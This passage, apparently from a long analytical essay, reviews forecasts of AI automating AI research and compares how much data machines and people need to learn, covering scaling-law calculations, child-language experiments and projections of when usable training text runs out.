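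Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computing power in training and partly because researchers find ways to use it better. Suppose each accounted for half of the earlier pace. If only the second speeds up, it has to triple to double the total:

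½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple economic model that gives labor and computing power equal importance, progress in methods depends on the square root of each:

progress in methods ∝ √(researchers' work) × √(computing power for experiments)

Tripling progress without extra computing power then takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about twelve. The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate, however, and with the lower figure of 1.4, the same two formulas give only about three. Because of the square root, even a hundredfold increase in researchers' work would speed up progress in methods only tenfold if computing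 power for experiments stayed fixed.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed doubts that automated research, however fast, would lead quickly to general ability. In his May essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a system can't become good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for that practice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects AI that improves itself inside a data center to keep improving on tests without becoming much more useful outside it.

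Reed thinks programming is unusual because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. A model can read any number of books about negotiation without seeing a record of each move in a real negotiation and its result. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

Better sample efficiency wouldn't fix this, because a system that needs a thousand times less data still needs some. Reed also rejects simulation as a substitute, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated negotiation was realistic without real ones to compare it with. Even in programming, according to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. In business, some of the information doesn't exist yet. Customers reveal what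 they will pay for a new product only when someone offers it for sale.

Reed is right that no amount of learning efficiency can make up for having no data. But a new employee also starts with no experience of the firm, and becomes useful within weeks because people learn quickly from what happens at work. A machine that learned as fast could be deployed knowing little about negotiation and learn it on the job. It would still need practice, but far less than AI needs now.

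Reed anticipates this objection and replies that automated researchers couldn't develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This is less convincing, because a data center can hold a wide variety of games, software and mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games, which came after Reed wrote, is some evidence that a system can learn to adapt without practicing on the exact problem it will face. It is still uncertain whether a method that learns new games quickly would learn a new job quickly.

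Reed also argues only against a sudden jump to superintelligence, not against AI that gradually takes over most work. He expects companies to deploy AI in one industry after another, collecting data as they go, and suggests that the labs may do best to run some of those businesses themselves. This is close to what Patel described in June.

### Patel's change of mind

By November, Patel had become much more confident in the second plan. On November 13, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thought it would equal the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

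One reason was METR's finding, along with the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 within a summer, though spending measures how much they used AI, not how much it helped them.

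The other reason was the speed of AI's advances in mathematics, which Patel treats as a preview. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so an AI that proves theorems without asking interesting questions does only part of their job. AI companies, though, mainly want methods that work, and Patel thinks many such methods come from persistence and from connecting existing ideas. He describes an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If even the transformer was mostly a new combination of known parts, the lack of inventions in TasteVal matters less than it seems.

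*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a critic, Cindy Wu, who shares Reed's worry about measurement. Wu argued that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel replied that good measures of general progress already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new video game. The speed at which a model masters a new game is a direct measure of adaptation efficiency, so automated researchers could work on that limit as they would on any other benchmark.

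Wu's point about data is harder for Patel to answer. Patel cites a study he commissioned, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better network designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without outside experts. But in June Patel had emphasized the hundreds of experts that companies hire for each skill in the later stages of training. Automated AI researchers can filter text, but it isn't clear that they can replace a lawyer who knows what a good securities filing looks like. Patel still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything. His forecast depends on better learning methods making up for the lack of experts.

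### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak for such a forecast. On November 27, he appeared in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

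He doubts the software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real data. Better AI would have to find better methods fast enough to keep the process going until efficiency had improved many times over. METR's result shows that AI can speed up research, but Anthropic's supply of computing power was growing at the time, so the result is weak evidence of how far AI could improve through software alone. The square root in Cotra's calculation is another reason for caution, though progress might still be very fast despite diminishing returns.

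Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects limits such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. In 2025, he used the same reasoning to explain why he expected continual learning to arrive years earlier than Patel did. Patel has since moved most of the way toward his view.

Although Erdil's forecast is longer, he expects AI to overcome some of today's weaknesses well before 2040. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online store Steam and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

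## How much more data machines need than people

Kokotajlo expects data inefficiency to disappear once AI does the research, while Byrnes thinks that removing it will take an algorithm nobody has found. Their disagreement depends partly on how large the inefficiency is. The common claim that machines need a million times more data than people rests on a figure that varies greatly with what counts as data and which skill one compares.

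### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million. Recordings of family life give a similar figure. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) report in *The Richness of Experience* that one small child, whom they call Coral, heard roughly 10 million words a year, which would add up to 180 million by age 18.

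Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel estimates that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Training data | Multiple of a person's 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens | 1,000,000 |

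For 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the gap is between 50,000 and 500,000 fold, so Patel's description of it as "close to a million fold" is true only near the top of the range. Counting the person's words as tokens would lower these figures by a quarter, because English text has about four tokens for every three words.

People and language models have also learned different things. A model can write in dozens of programming languages and summarize the case law of several countries, which no person can do after hearing 200 million words. Even the language models of 2022 were better than people at guessing the next word. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much text a model needs to match a person at a particular skill, such as grammar, and for some skills a model needs much less than the ratio suggests.

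### Learning to drive

Patel's other main example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour and about 90,000 waking hours in the teenager's first 16 years.

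| Company | Hours of driving | Multiple of 20 hours' practice | Multiple of 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 75 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million | 3,700 |

Patel says the gap is still at least 1,000- to 10,000-fold after counting the teenager's earlier life. That fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's. Neither company's mileage is the size of its training set, because the cars drove many of these miles with software that already worked, and a company has little reason to train on every uneventful trip. But Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and each billion would add another 33 million hours.

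The companies are also aiming for something better than a new teenage driver, and their software has to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A human brain has thousands of times as many synapses, the connections between its neurons. If small networks need more data, some of the gap between machines and people comes from the size of the computer rather than from deep learning.

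Patel's case is stronger in robotics, because the person starts with no practice on the machine. Someone can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that handle complex, open-ended work.

### Evolution as pre-training

An obvious objection to this comparison is that evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps that experience should count as pre-training.

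Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because it is one of four chemical letters. That makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte per letter.) The largest models take up terabytes. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, or 25,000 for every bit in the genome, so evolution can't have set their strengths one by one.

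But a good learning method takes far less information to specify than the knowledge it produces. The program that trains a large language model can be a few hundred lines long. Convolution takes very little code but greatly reduces how much an image classifier has to learn. Patel accepts that evolution probably found good settings and loss functions for the brain. He had discussed this on his podcast with Adam Marblestone, who thinks the loss functions were the more important discovery.

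Some artificial systems support Marblestone's suggestion. DeepMind's Agent57, which received extra reward for reaching situations it had not seen before, was the first program to beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. Such rewards help most in games where random play almost never earns points. Byrnes, who has written a lot about the brain's reward system, doubts that rewards explain much of the gap. Either way, the genome is too small to hold as much knowledge as a trained model, but it could hold a learning method much better than gradient descent. Sutskever and Byrnes think people inherit such a method.

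Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill after pre-training, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. This reply is stronger, though it applies only to some skills. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its manual once. Deeper professional skills, such as the judgment needed for a good securities filing, still take hundreds of experts to teach.

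### Counting what children see

Children also learn from sights, sounds and touch, which a count of words leaves out. LeCun estimated the visual part in 2024. He assumed that 2 million optic nerve fibers each carry 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

2 million × 10 bytes × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 million gigabytes

A typical language model at the time was trained on about 20,000 gigabytes of text, so the child had received more than 50 times as much data.

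The essay that Byrnes was answering in the LessWrong discussion corrects this estimate. Measurements on the eyes of guinea pigs suggest that each fiber carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes, and the two eyes see much the same scene. By the age of 12, a child would then have received about 300,000 gigabytes through the eyes, compared with 80,000 for the largest published text collections of 2026. Allowing for how predictable text is, the child would have received about 15 times as much information, so by this count people do not learn from less data than machines do.

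Patel reaches a different total by estimating that a model would need tens to hundreds of billions of tokens to represent a childhood's worth of sensory experience. Models train on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, which is about 100 to 10,000 times as many for most combinations of these figures. The two estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much of the signal from the eye is useful, since a child who looks at a wall for an hour receives many bits but learns very little.

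The main reply to any such count is Byrnes's point about people born blind, or both deaf and blind. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully general intelligences. He cites no studies for this. Gwern gives a more qualified account, saying that deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, often remains normal. Even this is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence comes from the sheer quantity of sensory data. A small amount of the right kind of data may still be essential, since a blind child can learn from touch that objects have shapes and fall when dropped.

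Children may also get more from their data because they choose it. A toddler can drop a spoon again to see what happens, or ask what something is called, while a model in pre-training gets whatever data comes next. Gwern notes that well-chosen questions can in theory reduce the data needed by enough to account for the whole gap. But children don't seem to choose what they look at and do nearly well enough for that.

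### A video game without familiar objects

People bring a lot of knowledge to any new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps, using a simple platform game they built with ladders, spikes, monsters, a key and a door. A newcomer can guess most of the rules because they already know that ladders are for climbing, spikes hurt and keys open doors.

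The researchers then made versions that removed these clues but kept the underlying game the same. One version replaced the recognizable objects with plain colored blocks. Another added distracting blocks everywhere, so the real objects no longer stood out. Others used background patterns to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, made things that worked alike look different, or turned the whole game on its side so that gravity no longer pulled down the screen.

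Most of these changes made people much slower. When the researchers hid the main visual clues about objects at the same time, the average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved around almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing which moves worked. A reinforcement learning program, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, did about as well without recognizable objects as with them, because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike.

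Many famous comparisons are unfair because they ignore what people know before they start training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, studied 971,000 human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of thousands of years. A person can become a strong player in less than a year, but already knows things like what an army is before the first game.

Prior knowledge accounted for a factor of about ten in the experiment, which used one small game. Its full value is probably larger, because even the most confused players still understood that objects persist and that their own button presses moved something. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) showed the value of such knowledge by building ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, which then learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. The program was not a deep learning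 system, so the result doesn't show that a neural network could learn the same ideas from little data.

That question remains open because people's prior knowledge also needs explaining. If they aren't born with it, they learn it in childhood from limited experience, and how they do so is still unexplained. A language model has prior knowledge too, but it acquired that knowledge from trillions of tokens.

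### What a larger network would save

The remaining objection is that people may need less data because their brains are so large. Large networks need less data than small ones to reach the same error. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain, with its 150 trillion synapses, is about 15 times as large as the largest language models are thought to be.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for this effect in 2022, in the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law to the results:

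L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra error from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra error from finite data. The constants A and B set the size of the two errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

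The two extra errors add up, so a bigger model can remove only its own share. To find out how much data that saves, start with a developer who has a fixed amount of computing power. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model 1 percent larger means using about 1 percent less data. The larger model lowers the first extra error by about a percent of its value, and the smaller data set raises the second by about b percent of its value. At the best split, these changes cancel:

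a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The error from finite size is therefore b/a times the error from finite data, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the model become infinitely large, so that the error from finite size disappears. The model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, as long as the error from finite data grows to fill the space:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

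D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published exponents, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. An infinitely large model would therefore need about 8.5 times less data than a compute-optimal one. Patel rounds this to ten.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the Chinchilla data from one of the paper's plots and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected exponents are a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. B rises to about 2,085, but the saving hardly changes, at about 7.1.

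Developers often train small models on much more text than the best split requires, because small models are cheaper to run. Replacing one of these models with an infinitely large network would save more data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a reduction in data by a factor of about 55 with the published constants and about 170 with the corrected ones. Those 15 trillion tokens are 75,000 times a person's 200 million words, so the infinitely large network would still need about 400 to 1,400 times as much text as a person.

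According to the formula, a language model as big as a brain would learn far less from a person's lifetime of words than GPT-3 did from the internet. With 150 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens of training data, it would have a loss of about 3.6, compared with 2.0 for GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens. A loss of 3.6 is like choosing at random among 38 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.0 is like choosing among 7.

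Both numbers lie well outside the experiments, which used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and no fewer than 5 billion tokens. The formula also describes only one way of training, in which a standard network learns to predict the next token from about one pass through ordinary text. Any of the constants could change with a different objective, repeated passes or better-chosen data, and a slightly larger b makes an enormous difference over trillions of tokens. The calculation is therefore strong evidence against the idea that today's networks only need to be bigger. It can't show how much data another method would need, which is why Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

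### Methods that learn from less

Some deep learning systems already learn much faster than the usual comparisons suggest. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from random parameters and gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours, of play in each Atari game. Before each move, it tries a small sample of possible actions in its learned model of the game and devotes most of its search to the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old games with its newest model, so it learns more from the same experience.

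Researchers compare such programs with people using this score:

score = (program − random play) / (person − random play)

A score of 1 means equalling the human player, a games tester who also had about two hours of practice. Across 26 games, EfficientZero V2 had a median score of 1.29 and an average of 2.43. It beat the tester in 15 games and lost in 11. In Asterix it scored about 62,000 points to the tester's 8,500. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time between rewards, it scored 100 to the tester's 70,000. So gradient descent can match human data efficiency in fast games with frequent rewards, even without the tester's lifetime of prior knowledge. EfficientZero V2 tends to lose games where it helps to guess sensibly what to explore.

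Dreamer 4, by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap (2025), learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. It learned a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practiced inside that model. It did substantially better than earlier systems that had used 100 times more data. It learned most of how actions affect the game from only 100 hours of recordings that included the players' key presses, so plain video could supply much of the rest. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than three months of continuous play, which is longer than most people need to find a diamond.

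Machines have improved similarly on abstract puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming chip. It solved 44 percent of the public puzzles in the first version of Chollet's benchmark, which supplies very few examples, and 7 percent in the second version.

For language, the BabyLM Challenge asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 13. In the first round, held in 2023, the winning models did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding. That many words therefore seems to be enough for a network to learn much of how English works, but it is not enough for the knowledge and reasoning people expect from a chatbot.

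Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple texts, but this mostly didn't help. A hybrid of two standard training methods won the 2024 round, and the organizers found that scores in that round rose strongly with computing power. They later limited entrants to ten passes through the data, since no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person, if computing power were unlimited. Enlarging the network and rereading the text eventually made it memorize. They got around this by penalizing large parameters about 30 times as strongly as usual and averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks. Projecting the results to unlimited size, they estimated that their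 method would get as much out of 200 million tokens as the standard recipe gets out of about a billion.

That is a fivefold saving at almost exactly the amount of data a person gets, and unlike the Chinchilla calculation, it allows for repeated reading. This is real progress, but it is very small compared with a gap of 50,000-fold or more.

### Learning from one child's home

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. He said that if you train GPT-2 on the same amount, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (Wilkins, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, August 2026).

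Research by Raviv and colleagues is more encouraging about what a network can learn from so little data. It draws on *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026), which recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate network on the speech around each of eight of these children. The networks began with random parameters and no knowledge of sounds or words. *Science* published the research in November, according to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026).

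Each network's encoder divided the speech into slices of 20 milliseconds and learned to sort them into 512 kinds of sound. Its decoder then learned to predict which sound would come next. The network processed the recordings in their original order, one day at a time. After each day's recordings, it processed a selection of earlier speech again, mostly from recent days, to imitate how the brain is thought to replay memories during sleep.

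Coral's network learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds by about 15 months. The researchers then tested it on 649 common words from a standard questionnaire for parents. At 12 months, Coral understood 97 of these words. By 24 months, Coral understood an estimated 632, and the network had also learned nearly all of them at a similar pace. The networks for the other seven children gave similar results.

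The amount of speech and its repetition both mattered a great deal. With 10 percent of each day's recordings, Coral's network learned none of the 649 words, and with 30 percent it learned 80. Networks that heard everything one to about five times learned words poorly, while 25 to 30 exposures were enough. A child doesn't hear each day's speech 25 times, so the comparison depends on whether replaying memories in sleep has the same effect.

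The result is narrower than it may sound. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times, and the network didn't have to link the word to a meaning. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean computer-generated speech based on transcripts, which removed one of the hardest parts of listening. They adjusted three settings to each child, including the learning rate and the amount of replay, so the close match in pace is partly a result of that tuning. Parents reported which words their children understood only until the children were 16 months old, so the later figures for the children are projections.

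In an earlier experiment that did include meaning, a team trained a simple model on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a camera worn by a child named Sam, as Scientific American reported. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?* (2024).

Frank's remark and these experiments are compatible. A network can learn what words sound like from twenty or thirty million words, and it can learn to connect some of them to objects from a little video. But no network trained on only that much speech has yet learned to hold a conversation as a three-year-old does. The data gap is small for the parts of language that depend on frequent patterns, but very large for using language to say something sensible.

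### Paying for data with computing power

According to the LessWrong essay, most of the gap disappears once the comparisons are fair. The essay argues that closing the rest calls for familiar methods such as world models, replay, better rewards and larger networks. Most of these save data by using more computing power, so it concludes that there is no reason to expect either a long wait for AGI or an AGI that trains on a gaming chip.

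Much of this argument is convincing for driving and video games. The person has years of experience and a huge brain, while the machine has often had neither, and EfficientZero V2 shows how much a better method can learn from two hours of play. The argument is weaker for language. It relies on the child's sensory data, though blind people learn language without most of it, and on the size of the brain, which accounts for a factor of only about ten under the Chinchilla formula for a well-proportioned model. Each of the other remedies has worked in some limited setting, but nobody has combined them in a system that learns language, physical skills and social understanding from a childhood's worth of experience, so it is still a guess that together they would be enough.

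The claim about computing power has better support. EfficientZero V2 searches before every move, Dreamer 4 trains in its own simulation, Kim and Kotha's method trains several networks instead of one, and Coral's network needed dozens of repetitions. The author acknowledges exceptions. In 2026, researchers trained a network on 160 million tokens of moving grid patterns, each produced by a simple hidden rule, before giving it any ordinary text. It then learned language about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and ended with lower error, apparently because it had practiced working out rules from examples. This saved both data and computing power.

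Byrnes could also point out that a survey of existing methods is weak evidence about a method nobody has discovered. Every known way of saving data might use a lot of resources because researchers have been working with the same kind of network and the same learning rule. The author answers that the brain's learning rule had to work with slow, noisy cells and would probably have no advantage on a modern chip, and that a decade of attempts to improve on standard gradient descent has produced only modest gains. This is a reason to doubt that a better learning rule alone would close the gap, but less reason to doubt that the brain organizes its learning in some other way that would.

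A company can benefit from using more computing power to make up for a shortage of data, even if a lot of computing replaces only a little data. It can buy more chips every year, while people keep writing new text at about the same speed.

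## Whether training data will run out

A data-hungry method can keep improving in practice as long as developers can find or make more data. Public text on the web grows by roughly 0 to 10 percent a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How much text there is

The usual starting point is an estimate by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They take the size of Google's index as a guide to the part of the web that search engines can reach, and multiply the number of pages by the average amount of text on each:

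250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. A simulation that allows for this range gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of the web is junk, and filtering experiments suggest that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of it without hurting the model. But they can also train on the same text more than once, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as multiplying the stock by three to five. If we take middle values, with 20 percent of the text usable and repetition multiplying it by four, the effective stock is about 410 trillion tokens, close to the figure in the paper's projection. In their 2024 summary, they estimate it at about 300 trillion.

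The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues average that trend with a second projection based on computing power. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla results recommend, a training run of C arithmetic operations needs this many tokens:

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 410 trillion tokens of text. In the median projection, demand equals the available stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train smaller models on more text would reach that limit about a year sooner.

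The 2022 version of the forecast predicted a shortage of high-quality text by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). The revision gave a later date, partly because researchers had learned to get more out of the text they had. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 also warns of "peak data" between 2026 and 2032, according to Data Stewards, but this is the same range as in the revision and probably the same forecast, so it adds little evidence.

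### The forecast in 2026

Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the size of their training sets, so the forecast can be only partly checked. A table by Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024) and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 (April 2025), which matches the forecast's 2.4-fold growth. Growth then seems to have stalled, at least among open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, whereas the trend from 10 trillion in 2024 would have reached about 58 trillion. Epoch's table also includes an outlier, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with 150 trillion tokens. It lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, so the larger number may be an estimate inferred from computing power.

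Computing power is closer to the forecast. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the text would run out. At the recent growth rate of five-fold a year, training runs would reach that level in just under three years, which again would be in 2028.

The published totals also contain less human writing than they used to. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a training set of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic, or written by a model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix of 20 trillion tokens, for which a data company generated over 8 trillion. The K2-Horizon team collected several large web crawls but sorted only 6.75 trillion tokens of web text by quality. So either good human text is already scarce, or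 generated text is more useful than the next-best web page. The team's experience favors the second explanation, because its largest gains came from new and varied data, most of it synthetic.

Prices suggest that the best human text is scarce too. *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌* (刘 and 段, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, reports that Google pays about $60 million a year for Reddit posts and that OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp over $250 million across five years. AI companies have also been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026).

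Far more text is private than public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely breach privacy. Paying people to write is also impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

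### Making the same text go further

Because demand grows so fast, even a large saving buys little time. If a method makes the available text go f times as far, the delay is roughly:

years gained = ln f ÷ ln 2.4

Doubling the value of the text gains less than ten months, and a tenfold improvement gains about two years and seven months.

The simplest method is to read the text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how quickly repetition loses its value. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula to the results:

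D′ = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful.

| Times the model reads the text | Worth this many times as much fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

After a model has read the same data about 16 times, extra computing power improves it very little. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in computer code can double the effective amount of data, even for tasks that involve only ordinary language. Neither result justifies moving the 2028 date much later, because the forecast already accounts for several readings of every page.

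*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more out of a fixed collection of documents by using the connections between them. The method first searches the collection for related pairs, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. It then trains the model to write one member of a pair when given the other. Finally, the model writes new documents, using ones from the collection as seeds. From a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, it produced an essay on espresso machines. The method uses no stronger model, so any improvement has to come from the original text.

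In their main experiment, each model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens in all.

| Training data | Average accuracy on question tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, read 20 times | 47.7% |
| The same 10 billion, read 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens | 50.0% |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2% |

The synthetic text thus gave 42 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. In a larger experiment the share was 48 percent, although the full benefit was under two percentage points. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of unique text, as it often does, the method is worth roughly three times as much text, or about 15 months. But in the main experiment 15 percent of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 2 percent of the real ones. The synthetic rate fell to 9 percent when the model had more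 text to learn from.

Some useful training data contains no language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that grid patterns from cellular automata helped a network learn language faster. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbors, as in Conway's Game of Life. They used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell, and generated a different rule for every sequence with a small random neural network. Because each rule is new, the model has to work it out and can't rely on memorized sequences.

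This practice prepared the models better than about ten times as much ordinary text did. But even the best speed-up, 1.6-fold in a model with 3 billion parameters, would delay a shortage by only about six months. The effect on reasoning was small. On a test of school mathematics, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. Nobody has published a test of the method on a model close in size to the leading ones.

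### Synthetic text by the trillion

Most synthetic text in large training sets comes from a simpler process, in which an existing model rewrites real documents. It may reword an article or turn it into questions and answers. About 6.5 trillion of the tokens generated for Arcee's models are web text rewritten this way. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a refinement in which the rewriting model focuses on what the model in training has not yet learned.

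A model asked for a million exercises tends to write the same few over and over. To prevent this, the K2-Horizon team built each request from independent attributes chosen at random, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. They also based some of the text on documents retrieved from the web. To test for variety, they compressed samples of the generated text, since repetitive text compresses more.

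K2-Horizon's developers didn't check most of the answers in their synthetic training data. They argue that a long solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would do more harm than good. The largest K2-Horizon model scored about as well as other open models of its size on many tests, so unchecked synthetic text evidently does no great harm when mixed with real text.

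*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and trains small models only on synthetic text. These models needed 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than comparable models and scored highest for their size on a test of factual accuracy. The synthetic text was still generated from human-written text, and the developers consider sources such as Wikipedia better for this than ordinary web pages.

These successes may be hard to repeat at the frontier. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on a stronger model's text improves quickly and then levels off near the stronger model's ability. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to generate its training data.

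### Model collapse

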